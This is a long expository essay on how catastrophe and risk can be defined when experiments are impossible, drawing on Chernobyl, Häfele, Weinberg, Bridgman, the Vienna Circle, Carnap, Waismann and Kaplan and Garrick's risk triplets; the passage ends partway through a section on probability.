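# Defining catastrophic risk when outcomes cannot be tested experimentally

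## Why can some disasters not be studied by trial and error?

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does harm on a very large scale, such as a severe reactor accident, a nuclear war or, at the extreme, human extinction. Engineers, risk analysts and philosophers all study such events, but they do not always mean the same thing by "catastrophe" or "risk". This matters little for everyday dangers, because data can clarify what is meant. Anyone unsure what an insurer means by the risk of a car crash can look at figures from millions of crashes. For some catastrophes there are no such figures, and nobody may let the event happen to collect them. The terms must then be defined in some other way, and how exact the definitions can be depends first on why the trials are missing.

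On 26 April 1986, staff at unit 4 of Chernobyl, a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, were testing a safety measure. *Turbine Tests Blamed for Nuclear Fire*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports a Soviet spokesman as saying they wanted to see whether a turbine could supply the station with electricity during an accident. During the test, the reactor's power rose out of control and destroyed the unit.

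The International Atomic Energy Agency published two accounts of the causes of the Chernobyl accident. The first, from 1986, relied on a Soviet explanation that blamed an unlikely series of rule violations by the operators. The second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), devoted much more space to the reactor's design. Water boiled inside the reactor's core, and the design documents stated that more steam would weaken the chain reaction. Studies after the accident found that more steam strengthened it in steady operation. The control rods, which the operators used to stop the reactor, also had a fault. Each absorbing rod had a length of graphite beneath it, and when a fully withdrawn rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Engineers altered the rods after the accident.

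Engineers ordinarily learn by building something, watching it fail, finding the cause and changing the design. Makers of jet engines do this deliberately, building a full-scale prototype and working out the problems on it. A broken engine on a test stand costs money, but the failure at Chernobyl destroyed a reactor and released radioactive material over the surrounding country. No engineer would deliberately cause such an accident to learn how to design better control rods.

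### Häfele's argument

The German reactor designer Wolf Häfele explained why trial and error fails for reactors in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), thirteen years before Chernobyl. He promoted nuclear energy, and the public's opposition had surprised him. He wanted to understand why the debate about safety never seemed to end. Goumri (2022) reads him as extremely confident that an accident was improbable, which makes his conclusion more interesting, because it implies that his own side could not win the debate.

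He begins with the safety devices, each of which has a small probability of failing. Engineers can add backup devices to make the probability of total failure as small as they like, but they cannot make it zero.

Häfele traces the remaining danger to a gap between laws of nature and particular cases. Newton's law covers every falling body, but to predict how one apple will fall, somebody has to measure where it is and how it is moving. Physicists call such facts initial and boundary conditions. The laws do not supply these facts, and no measurement captures all of them with full accuracy. People could, at least in principle, learn all the relevant laws, but they can only reduce their ignorance of the conditions, never eliminate it. Häfele calls the danger left by this ignorance the residual risk.

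Trial and error is the usual way to reduce that ignorance. A machine breaks under conditions that nobody thought to measure, and engineers use what they learn to build a better one. Reactors can't be studied this way because the consequences of the trials reach too far. Häfele writes that "every country is too small for that", and that eventually the globe is too small as well. Theory and experiment can therefore no longer correct one another, and arguments about what lies below the level of the residual risk "necessarily and ultimately remain inconclusive". He coined the word "hypotheticality" for this condition. He also found it in forecasts of human effects on the climate and in the strategy of nuclear war, which no general staff can practise.

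Häfele's argument is good, but two of its steps support less than he claimed. He had little doubt that engineers understood the laws governing a part such as a control rod, and he thought the risk came from unmeasured conditions. But the designers at Chernobyl were wrong about how their own reactor behaved. Physicists can calculate whether steam strengthens the reaction in a given core, and the answer in the design papers was wrong. Such mistakes add to the residual risk, and a safety analysis will not reveal them if the analyst has made them too.

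The other weak step is the claim that trial and error is impossible. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, argue that it happens all the time, because putting a new technology to use is itself an experiment. Theories of reactor safety need observations, as other theories do, and the observations that test them are the accidents they are meant to prevent. Their best example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry reactor in the United States, which began when someone used a candle to look for leaks. The *Reactor Safety Study*, the official American analysis of how a reactor could fail, led by Norman Rasmussen, had not considered that a fire in cable insulation could start a major accident. Later tests that took candles into account found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

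Learning from an accident is trial and error, even though nobody planned the trial. Häfele's "impossible" therefore has to mean "unacceptable", since people do learn from unacceptable events when they happen. His argument still shows that nobody can arrange the trial when an answer is needed. Somebody who has to decide today whether to build a reactor cannot wait for the accident that would settle the matter. Krohn and Weyer's reply also fails if the disaster is large enough, because learning from an accident requires survivors with the means to build a better machine.

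### Eight billion mice

Häfele took part of his vocabulary from the American physicist Alvin Weinberg. Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that are stated in scientific language, about mice, valves or cancers for example, but that scientists have no means of answering.

The first concerns very small doses of radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, a two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, and for X-rays a rem and a roentgen are nearly the same.) Standard-setting bodies at the time accepted a yearly dose of about that size for groups of the public, so it mattered whether the increase was real. Weinberg estimated that testing this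 directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

The experiment needs so many mice because mutations occur by chance, so even two untreated groups will differ. If the expected number of mutations in a group is *m*, the actual count will commonly differ from it by about √*m*. The radiation adds 0.005*m*, so *m* has to be 40,000 for this increase just to equal the chance variation. Since any given mutation occurs in very few mice, observing 40,000 mutations takes an enormous colony. The number of mice needed also grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the dose quadruples it. Weinberg's figures fit this pattern, since raising the dose about thirtyfold cuts the requirement roughly nine-hundredfold, to some 10 million mice.

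Weinberg's other calculation concerns a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts estimate its probability by drawing a tree of failures, in which each branch starts with the failure of some part, and combining the known failure rates of the parts. If two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, independently of each other, both will fail together once in a million. Multiplying probabilities in this way gives figures such as one accident in 10 million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Weinberg distrusted the result for two reasons. Nobody can prove that the tree contains every way of failing, and the fire that a candle started at Browns Ferry three years later supported his doubt. Nobody can check the total against experience either, since that would mean something like building 1,000 reactors, running them for 10,000 years and counting the accidents.

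Even this experiment would be a poor one. It amounts to 10 million reactor-years, so if the estimate is right, the expected number of accidents is one, and there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. The German reactor-safety organisation GRS counts 415 reactors now operating worldwide. With that many reactors, the experiment would take about 24,000 years, and the reactors being tested would no longer be in use by the end.

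### Unanswerable, or unanswered so far?

In a July 1972 letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Harvey Brooks found Weinberg's distinction useful but complained that it did not separate two kinds of question. Some are inherently beyond the procedures of science, while others are beyond them at present because of the state of knowledge and may later become answerable. Weinberg's examples include both kinds.

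The objection is fair. Weinberg conceded that enough time and money could conceivably settle the questions about the mice and the reactors. But he also counted the question of which branches of science deserve support as trans-scientific, and that is a value judgement, which no amount of money can settle. Brooks's point can be taken further, because a single example may contain both kinds of question. More data or better theory could establish how large the effect of 150 millirems is, but no finite experiment could show that the effect is exactly zero. According to Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits*, Brooks used to make the general point that nobody can prove an event impossible if no law of nature forbids it.

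That essay, which Weinberg first published in 1985, also describes how evidence about accident rates builds up as reactors run. Time, he wrote, "annihilates uncertainty in estimates of accident probability". Rasmussen's study had put the chance of a core melting, in the common type of American reactor, at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. A core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, after only 700 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt that early was between 3 and 4 per cent, although Weinberg thought that differences between that reactor and the ones Rasmussen had studied explained most of the discrepancy. Another 1,500 reactor-years then passed without a melt. If the true rate had been as high as one in 1,000, the chance of this would have been only 22 per cent.

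It does so for rates of one in thousands. But fifteen hundred reactor-years provide almost no evidence about an accident that happens once in 10 million, and the operating record will remain far too short for as long as matters to a regulator. Progress on the question of low radiation doses has also been slow. In May 2025 an American presidential order called the proportional model of radiation risk "flawed". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless kept the model in its proposed rule because it found no agreed alternative, as Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Meanwhile, large studies of nuclear workers have added evidence that low doses raise the risk of cancer. So Brooks was right that progress on the question was possible, but more than half a century later the regulator still has no consensus to work from.

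### Three obstacles

Häfele and Weinberg described different problems. A trial may be too destructive, the event may be too rare, or the situation may occur only once.

Rarity is the only obstacle to the mouse experiment, which would harm no people but would need more mice than are available to detect so faint an effect. More money and time help with rarity, as the record of core melts shows, but not with destructiveness. Researchers could melt a reactor core beside a city next month and learn a great deal, but the harm would be unacceptable. The best available substitute is a smaller or partial trial, such as the separate tests of pressure vessels, pumps and control rods that Häfele describes, although it is difficult to infer how the whole reactor would behave from tests of its parts.

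A situation that occurs only once is harder to define, because in a sense every event occurs only once. A particular solar eclipse will never happen again, but astronomers can predict it to the minute because well-tested laws cover it and they can measure the quantities needed to apply those laws. The difficulty arises when no such law exists. Weinberg's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do. Averages over large classes of people were little use to him because he was dealing with one man in one situation. The climate is another example. Scientists know its physics much better, but they have only one Earth to test it on. If the world warms and some regional pattern of rain fails, nobody can run the century again with one condition changed.

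These obstacles often come together. A catastrophic reactor accident is both destructive and rare. A war fought with thousands of nuclear weapons would be too destructive to try and could not be repeated under the same conditions. Nobody knows how rare such a war is. Human extinction adds another difficulty, since no one would be left to correct the theory.

### What a definition can cure

All of this concerns missing facts, which are easily confused with unclear words but need different treatment. For example, Rasmussen's study supplies figures for the sentence "The worst reactor accident would cause heavy casualties." Weinberg quotes them in *Science and Its Limits*: 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 early illnesses, and 1,500 delayed cancers a year among 10 million exposed people.

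"Casualties" is ambiguous. The early count is 3,300 if the word means only the dead, and 48,300 if it also includes the injured and sick. "Heavy" is vague. It has a single meaning, roughly "many for an event of this kind", but no exact number at which it starts to apply. 48,300 is clearly heavy and three is clearly not, but careful speakers will hesitate over some numbers in between. The uncertainty about the delayed cancers comes from ignorance. Almost all of them come from doses below 1,000 millirems a year, where the effect on health is very hard to estimate, so two people could agree completely about the words and still not know whether those cancers would occur.

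A definition removes the ambiguity by stating which meaning is intended. It can also remove the vagueness by setting a number, though the number will be somewhat arbitrary, and a toll just below it will be hardly better than one just above. It cannot supply the missing facts. Häfele met the same mixture of problems when he asked whether a plant with a tenth of another's failure rate is really ten times safer. It certainly is if "safe" means having a low failure rate, but he doubted that the wider public meant only that, and he called the problem partly semantic. *Risiko, Unsicherheit und Undeutlichkeit*, a later work by Häfele, Renn and Erdmann, lists hypotheticality, uncertainty and *Undeutlichkeit* (indistinctness) separately.

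Sometimes, though, a study can define harm in a way that doesn't depend on an unknowable fact. Weinberg suggested that accident studies should count illnesses and deaths only among people who received high doses, where the science is reliable. For everyone else, the study would give the total dose in man-rems (the number of people multiplied by the average dose in rems) without converting it into cancers. When the American Physical Society reviewed Rasmussen's work, it attributed 10,000 further deaths over 30 years to doses averaging 250 millirems a year among 10 million people. Under Weinberg's scheme, the review would instead have reported 2.5 million man-rems a year, with no estimate of the deaths, whose number would still be unknown.

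## Can a word be clear when nothing can test its use?

Stating which meaning one intends helps only if the word has a meaning. In the 1920s and 1930s, some physicists and philosophers argued that a word has no meaning where nobody can test its use. If they were right, "everyone dies" would be meaningless, and no estimate of its probability could be right or wrong.

### Bridgman's pressure gauges

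The American physicist Percy Bridgman faced this problem in his laboratory at Harvard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and all the known gauges broke down along the way. He could still use the word "pressure", but he couldn't tell what the pressure was until he devised a new way to measure it.

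Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, held that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view later called operationalism. The length of a house lot is the number someone gets by laying a rod along it, end over end, and counting. Surveyors of large areas instead measure angles between beams of light, and astronomers can use only light. Bridgman considered these strictly different concepts that share the name "length" only because the methods give the same numbers wherever people can use more than one. Because a concept requires an operation, he concluded that concepts are "undefined and meaningless in regions as yet untouched by experiment".

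His best evidence was Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how anyone could check this for events that are far apart, and described a procedure using light signals. Observers moving relative to one another can get different answers from it. Physicists had confidently used an ordinary word that did not work as they supposed beyond the range of their experience. Anyone who thinks "catastrophe" is perfectly clear, without ever having had to apply it to the end of the world, might be making the same mistake.

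A doctor can establish that one person is dead, and a census can establish how many people are alive, but nobody would be left to confirm that everyone had died. On a strict reading of Bridgman's rule, the sentence "everyone dies" is therefore meaningless. Bridgman did allow that people will inevitably talk about regions that no experiment has reached, but he thought they should be fully conscious of how loose such talk is.

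"Civilisation collapses" has the opposite problem, because survivors could test it in several ways. They could count the population, measure electricity output, or check whether any government still collected taxes. By Bridgman's rule, these are three different concepts of collapse. Different ways of measuring length can share one word because their results agree, but the results of these three tests need not agree. An epidemic might kill a third of the population while the government continues to collect taxes.

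### Verification without a witness

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to tie all factual claims to experience, applied a similar test to whole sentences. Its leader, Moritz Schlick, wrote in *Meaning and verification* (1936) that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." His example of a sentence that fails the test is a friend's request to go to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. Every word is familiar, but nobody can grant the request until the friend explains what would count as three times as blue.

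Schlick dismissed some sentences as meaningless, but he accepted sentences about extinction. When asked how anyone could verify a statement about the future, he answered that one can wait. Waiting works for a war or a famine, because people survive to observe the result, but it fails for the death of everyone. Schlick, however, required only that verification be logically possible, meaning that someone can describe what would verify the sentence without breaking the rules for using its words. He considered the claim that the stars would keep to their courses if every mind disappeared. He agreed that nobody could verify it, but he called the obstacle "merely empirical" and held that it did not affect the claim's meaning.

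Schlick took that claim from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, whose criticisms he was answering. Lewis's *Experience and Meaning* (1934) distinguishes two senses of "verifiable". In the first, a person can recognise what would verify a sentence. In the second, the person can also get into a position to observe it. A sentence needs to be verifiable only in the first sense to have meaning, though being sure that it is true may require the second. Schlick agreed, but the two men explained a world without observers differently. Schlick argued that experience does not need a subject, so verification without a mind is logically possible. Lewis said only that people can imagine what a mind like theirs would perceive if one were present. Lewis's explanation is easier to accept because it doesn't require an experience that belongs to nobody.

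### Truth conditions and evidence

Both men relied on a distinction between truth conditions and evidence. The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true, and the evidence is whatever gives someone reason to think those circumstances hold. Lewis's example was the far side of the moon, which nobody had seen in 1934 and which a Soviet probe photographed in 1959. It is much more natural to say that the photographs helped answer a question people had understood all along than to say that they changed what the question meant. But the meaning of "there are mountains on the far side of the moon" would have changed that year if a sentence's meaning were the available method of checking it.

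Weinberg's mouse example supports the same conclusion. Testing the effect of 150 millirems of radiation would take 8 billion mice, so nobody will ever run the experiment. But Weinberg could calculate that number only because he already knew what the claim meant, and therefore what the experiment would have to detect.

People can understand a statement they have no way to test if they already know its words and the rules for combining them. They understand "everyone dies" because they know what it is for a person to die and how the word "everyone" turns a statement about one person into a statement about all people. A child can understand a story about a war on Mars in the same way.

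In 1938 Bridgman himself admitted that equating meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He had counted mental operations alongside physical ones from the start, and he eventually stopped claiming any ultimate privilege for laboratory instruments, though he still preferred them. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that the rule excludes almost nothing if mental operations count, and too much if only laboratory procedures do. On the looser reading, imagining a census that finds nobody alive would be enough to give "everyone dies" a meaning.

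Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Donald Gillies, is that if a measurement defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the measurement is valid. Suppose a government agency defined the collapse of civilisation as a halving of electricity output. People would still ask whether that was a good measure, and the question makes sense only if "collapse" already means more than that.

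Rudolf Carnap, who had belonged to the Vienna Circle, relaxed the demand for verification in a different way. His *Testability and Meaning* starts from the fact that even an ordinary sentence implies an endless series of predictions. Nobody can check them all, so observers can only confirm the sentence by degrees. They can confirm statements about extinction in the same way. For example, astronomers who measured the size and path of an approaching asteroid could confirm "everyone will die" to some degree well before the impact.

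### Where the reply runs out

These replies show that "everyone dies" is clear, even though extinction would leave nobody to investigate it. They do much less to show that "civilisation collapses" is clear. That sentence is the less clear of the two, although it is easier to test because a collapse would leave people who could investigate it.

Suppose that war and famine reduce the world's population from 8 billion to 3 billion over ten years. Most of the northern hemisphere loses its electricity, but several countries in South America keep their courts, universities and vaccine factories. Has civilisation collapsed? Two people could agree on every one of these facts and still disagree about the answer, and no further observation would help them. (The decision analyst Ronald Howard based a check for forecasts, the clarity test, on this kind of case.)

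Here, familiar words become unclear when combined in a new way. A bridge has collapsed when it has fallen and no longer carries traffic. A civilisation does many things, and nobody has settled how many of them must stop, over how much of the world, or for how long, before it has collapsed. Schlick's friend with the blue sky had the same problem, and the solution in both cases is to say what one means.

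The phrase "humanity loses its potential", which is important in discussions of existential catastrophe, is harder still to apply. Suppose people live comfortably on Earth for another million years and never settle anywhere else. Whether they lost their potential depends on what they could have done instead and whether it would have been better. Someone who watched the whole million years would not have observed the alternative, and deciding whether it was better would also require a value judgement.

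Bridgman was therefore wrong that words mean nothing where experiments cannot test their use, but he had good reason to distrust them there. People settle the rules for using a word as they need them. Every generation has had to tell the living from the dead, but none has had to decide whether a half-ruined world has lost its civilisation, so the usual meaning of "collapse" gives little guidance.

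### Replacing the word

When a word lacks rules for its use, someone can supply them. Carnap called this explication, by which he meant replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves the same purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he introduced the term in a 1945 paper and explained it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One of his examples was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could make many more general statements about the animals that remained.

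Carnap judged a replacement for a concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place, though not identical. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

An explication also needs a rough statement of which meaning is at issue. Suppose a planner of emergency services uses "catastrophe" for a disaster that kills a very large number of people, and proposes to replace it with "at least 10 million deaths within one year from one cause". (Authors who use such thresholds choose very different numbers.)

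The proposal does badly on similarity. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people in a week would qualify, as it should. But cardiovascular disease, which kills well over 10 million people every year, would count as a catastrophe annually even though people don't see it as a disaster. Neither the Chernobyl accident nor a famine that killed 9 million people a year for 30 years would qualify, despite the famine's total of 270 million deaths.

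The definition gives an exact number of deaths, but "one cause" is ambiguous. Imagine a war in which weapons kill 4 million people within a year, hunger kills 5 million and disease kills 3 million. This is a catastrophe if the war counts as the one cause of all 12 million deaths, but not if weapons, hunger and disease count as separate causes, because none of the three reaches the threshold alone. "Within one year" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a calendar year or any period of twelve months.

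The definition is fruitful for some purposes. Historians could count such events, statisticians could estimate how often they occur, and forecasters could compare the chances of a pandemic and a war on the same scale. Comparisons across centuries are less useful, because 10 million deaths are one person in 800 today but would have been one in 50 when the world had 500 million people. The definition is also unlikely to yield many laws of the kind Carnap wanted. A plague and a war with equal death tolls may have nothing else in common, so a general statement about how such events start, or how people recover from them, would probably be false.

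Some of the definition's simplicity is worth giving up. A better version would be "at least 10 million more deaths than expected, within any period of twelve months, as a result of one event and its consequences". This excludes cardiovascular disease, because those deaths are expected, and counts deaths from wartime hunger and disease towards the war. The planner also needs a method for estimating expected deaths and a rule for deciding where an event's consequences end. The new version still excludes the slow famine, so a planner who cares about slow disasters should change the period as well.

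An explication of this kind can be better or worse for a purpose, but not true or false. The revised version suits someone planning hospitals and food stores, but it would be a poor choice for someone who wants to know whether humanity has a future.

### Has the planner changed the subject?

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that a method like this cannot solve typical philosophical problems, because they concern the concepts people already have. Laying down rules for a new concept, he wrote, is "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

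The general complaint, as Sundell (2020) puts it in *Changing the Subject*, is that someone who asks about Fs and gets an answer about Gs has not had their question answered. Belleri (2021) describes the change in terms of a word's extension, which is the set of things it applies to, and its intension, which is roughly the condition that determines what it would apply to in any possible situation. The planner's first definition changed both, because it included heart disease and excluded Chernobyl.

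Carnap replied that concepts are tools. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but not specialised enough for some jobs. This is a good defence of the planner, who has a definite job to do. But it doesn't help someone whose question was about the old concept, and Strawson never denied that exact concepts are useful in science.

A better reply, at least for catastrophes, is that the old concept often gives no answer for the new one to contradict. Ordinary usage does not settle whether civilisation has collapsed in the half-ruined world, so a rule for such cases completes the original question rather than replacing it. The reply fails where usage is already firm, as it is for heart disease, which nobody would call a new catastrophe every year.

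In recent decades the debate has moved to conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving concepts. One defence is that a topic can stay the same even if a word comes to apply to somewhat different things. Zoologists were still talking about fish after they excluded whales. Sundell thinks the project can be defended against one reading of the objection. Pinder, in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that "changing the subject" is an unfair summary of Strawson's critique, and sets out that critique in more detail. *The Old Problem Problem* argues that the objection still has no fully satisfactory answer.

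Whether the subject has changed depends on what the questioner wanted, so a general answer may not be necessary. An official who asks how many hospital beds to prepare for a catastrophe can accept an answer about 10 million deaths, but the same answer changes the subject for a historian who asks whether civilisation could recover from a nuclear war. Forecasters can avoid misleading the historian by reporting their figure as the probability of 10 million deaths rather than the probability of "catastrophe".

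### Cases that no definition has settled

Even a definition that everyone accepts may not settle a case its makers never imagined. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann, another former member of the Vienna Circle, called this the open texture of concepts. The German term was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces the English phrase to a suggestion by the philosopher William Kneale.

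*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes Waismann's example of a cat in the next room. A visitor sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is an extraordinary cat or a new species. Waismann meant this as an argument against verificationism. As Margalit explains it in *Open Texture*, nobody can foresee every possible situation, so no set of rules can fix the use of an empirical word in all of them. Nobody can therefore conclusively verify a sentence containing such a word.

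Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but setting a minimum height makes it precise. "Gold" seemed to have a precise definition in terms of its spectrum, but Waismann asked what chemists would say about a substance that passed every test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation. Nobody knows in advance which cases a definition will fail to cover, so he wrote that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

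In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami traces the idea to Wittgenstein and objects that Waismann blurs questions of meaning with questions of knowledge. The cat example can cause this confusion. When the cat grows, the visitor may conclude that it never was a cat, which is a point about evidence. Or he may know everything about the creature and still have no rule for what to call it, and only then is the word itself unclear.

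"Human extinction" is clear when it refers to an asteroid impact, but it can be unclear when it refers to gradual change. Suppose that parents in each generation alter their children's genes a little, and that this continues for 100,000 years. No generation dies of anything unusual, and all children closely resemble their parents. The people alive at the end could not have children with anyone living today, and they think and feel in ways that we would find alien. Humanity has become extinct if "humanity" means a species with roughly our biology, but not if it means us and all our descendants. Defining extinction as "everyone dies" doesn't settle the question, because every generation in this example dies and leaves children.

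Part of the difficulty is vagueness, because no single generation marks the change from one kind of being to the other. A biologist could remove the vagueness by setting a limit on genetic difference, but that would not determine whether the change is the outcome people feared when they talked about extinction. Until now, people could assume that the end of human beings meant the end of their descendants as well. The word "mother" once depended on a similar assumption. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's observation that technology can separate the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the child and the woman who raises it.

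Some philosophers think scientific terms avoid the problem because scientists can discover where their boundaries lie. On this view, "gold" refers to whatever has the underlying nature of gold. That may work for an element, which has an atomic number, but a lineage that changes slowly has no such boundary. Shapiro and Roberts also point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. Even if a biologist declared the altered descendants a new species, that would not settle whether anything valuable had been lost.

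When such a case arises, speakers can decide whether the old word applies, let it have two meanings, or coin new terms. New terms are the best choice for the altered descendants. "Biological extinction" could mean the end of the present species and "end of the lineage" the end of all descendants, and forecasters could give each its own probability. Unforeseen cases matter more in the study of catastrophes than in goldsmithing, because goldsmiths seldom meet a metal that nobody foresaw. The new terms will also have gaps. For example, it isn't clear whether the lineage has ended if the only remaining descendants are frozen embryos and nobody is alive to thaw them.

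## What does "risk" mean for an event that may happen only once?

A forecaster can replace "catastrophe" with a more exact term, such as "10 million deaths", but that still leaves "probability" and "risk", whose meanings experts have long disputed. One of the first things the Society for Risk Analysis did was set up a committee to define "risk". In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the risk analyst Stan Kaplan (1997) recalled that the committee worked for four years and then gave up. Its members suggested in their final report that it might be better not to define the word, and to let each author use it in their own way as long as they explained what they meant.

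Kaplan had struggled with such confusion for years, and he hung two "theorems" about it on his office wall. They said that half of the problems in the world come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning. When an argument started, he could often point to the theorem that explained it, and he found that this calmed people down. The proportions aren't meant literally, but people do use "risk" with different meanings.

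### Five senses of one word

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Sven Ove Hansson, 2005) distinguishes four common senses of "risk". A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, such as lung cancer in a smoker. It can also be the cause of such an event, such as smoking. In the third sense, risk is the probability of the event, and in the fourth it is the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Terje Aven (2010) defends another sense, in which risk is "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity.

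Consider the sentence "The new reactor is a smaller risk than the old one." The old reactor stands in open country, holds 100 tonnes of fuel, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. The new reactor holds 50 tonnes and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident, but it stands beside a city, so an accident would kill 5,000. It is also the first of its kind, so engineers have no operating record for it.

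| Meaning of "risk" | New reactor compared with old | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted event | 5,000 deaths against 100 | No |
| Cause of the event | 50 tonnes of fuel against 100 | Yes |
| Probability | 1 in 100,000 a year against 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Expected loss | 0.05 deaths a year against 0.01 | No |
| Uncertainty and severity | A worse accident in an untried design against a milder one in a familiar design | No |

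Two engineers could agree on every figure here and still disagree about which reactor is the smaller risk, because "risk" is ambiguous, as "casualties" was. Calling the cause a "hazard" helps. In an example from Kaplan and his colleague John Garrick, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a large liner.

Decision theorists use "risk" in another sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) also lists. A decision is "under risk" if the person choosing knows the probabilities, and "under uncertainty" otherwise. Strictly speaking, only textbook cases with fair dice and coins are decisions under risk. Hansson compares a gambler at a roulette table, who can calculate the odds, with an explorer entering an unknown jungle, who can only guess at the chance of meeting a tiger and may not know that some other dangers exist. He thinks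 decisions about new technology are more like the explorer's. Analysts who treat them like roulette have what he calls the "tuxedo syndrome", and may believe they have the dangers under control when they do not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* introduced expected loss into risk analysis as a meaning of "risk", and this is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. But technical definitions have had almost no effect on how everyone else uses the word, so an expert who says a reactor's risk is 0.05 deaths a year should expect the public to misunderstand.

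### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The most influential attempt at an exact definition appeared in the first issue of the Society's journal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that someone who asks about a risk is really asking three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? An answer consists of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, which together form a triplet. The risk is the set of all the triplets:

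*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

On this definition a risk is a list. The list for an imaginary chemical plant might have three lines:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.01101 |
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.00101 |
| Explosion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.00001 |

To fill in the last column, the analyst lists the scenarios from least to most severe and adds up the probabilities from the bottom. This works only if no event belongs to two scenarios. Plotted against the number of deaths, these totals make a staircase that descends to the right. A scenario such as "fire" covers many fires of slightly different sizes, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through the steps and call it the risk curve. Its height at any number of deaths is the probability of at least that many.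 If the analyst also records another kind of damage, such as lost property, the curve becomes a surface.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability "and" consequence, not probability "times" consequence. They considered it misleading to reduce a table like this to one number, as many people would, by multiplying each probability by the number of deaths. The leak, the fire and the explosion would then each come to 0.1 expected deaths a year, as if they were equally serious. The expected loss is only the average of the risk curve, and many different curves have the same average.

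Expected loss leaves out the most information when events are extreme. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, the same as a certainty of 1,000 deaths. In the certain case, a government knows what is coming and can prepare for it. In the other case, almost certainly nobody will die, but if anyone does, an eighth of humanity will. The figure of 1,000 describes neither outcome. The certain deaths are also not a risk in the ordinary sense, because, as Hansson points out, people speak of risk only when they do not know whether something will happen.

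The two cases have different risk curves, which show the probability of at least a given number of deaths. For the certain deaths, the probability is 1 up to 1,000 deaths and zero beyond that. For the unlikely disaster, it is one in a million up to a billion deaths. The curves cross, so neither risk is greater at every level of harm. Kaplan and Garrick thought that in such cases nobody can readily say which risk is bigger.

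Expected loss is still useful to an insurer with a million similar customers, because the total of many independent losses usually comes close to the expected figure. An event that may happen only once has no other losses to offset it. One serious position in ethics is that every death matters equally, so a decision-maker needs only the expected number even in a single case. A definition of "risk" should not decide for people whether to accept that position. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected-value definition "simple but insufficient" for this reason. A risk-averse decision-maker gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and has to know how likely they are.

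### A basket of 1,000 coupons

Each triplet contains a probability, but statisticians disagree about what a probability is. One school defines it as the result of repeated trials. On that view, nobody can give a probability for a nuclear war next year, because next year will happen only once. The other school defines it as how confident someone is. Kaplan and Garrick thought that both were right and were using one word for two ideas. They called the result of repeated trials a "frequency" and kept "probability" for the degree of confidence.

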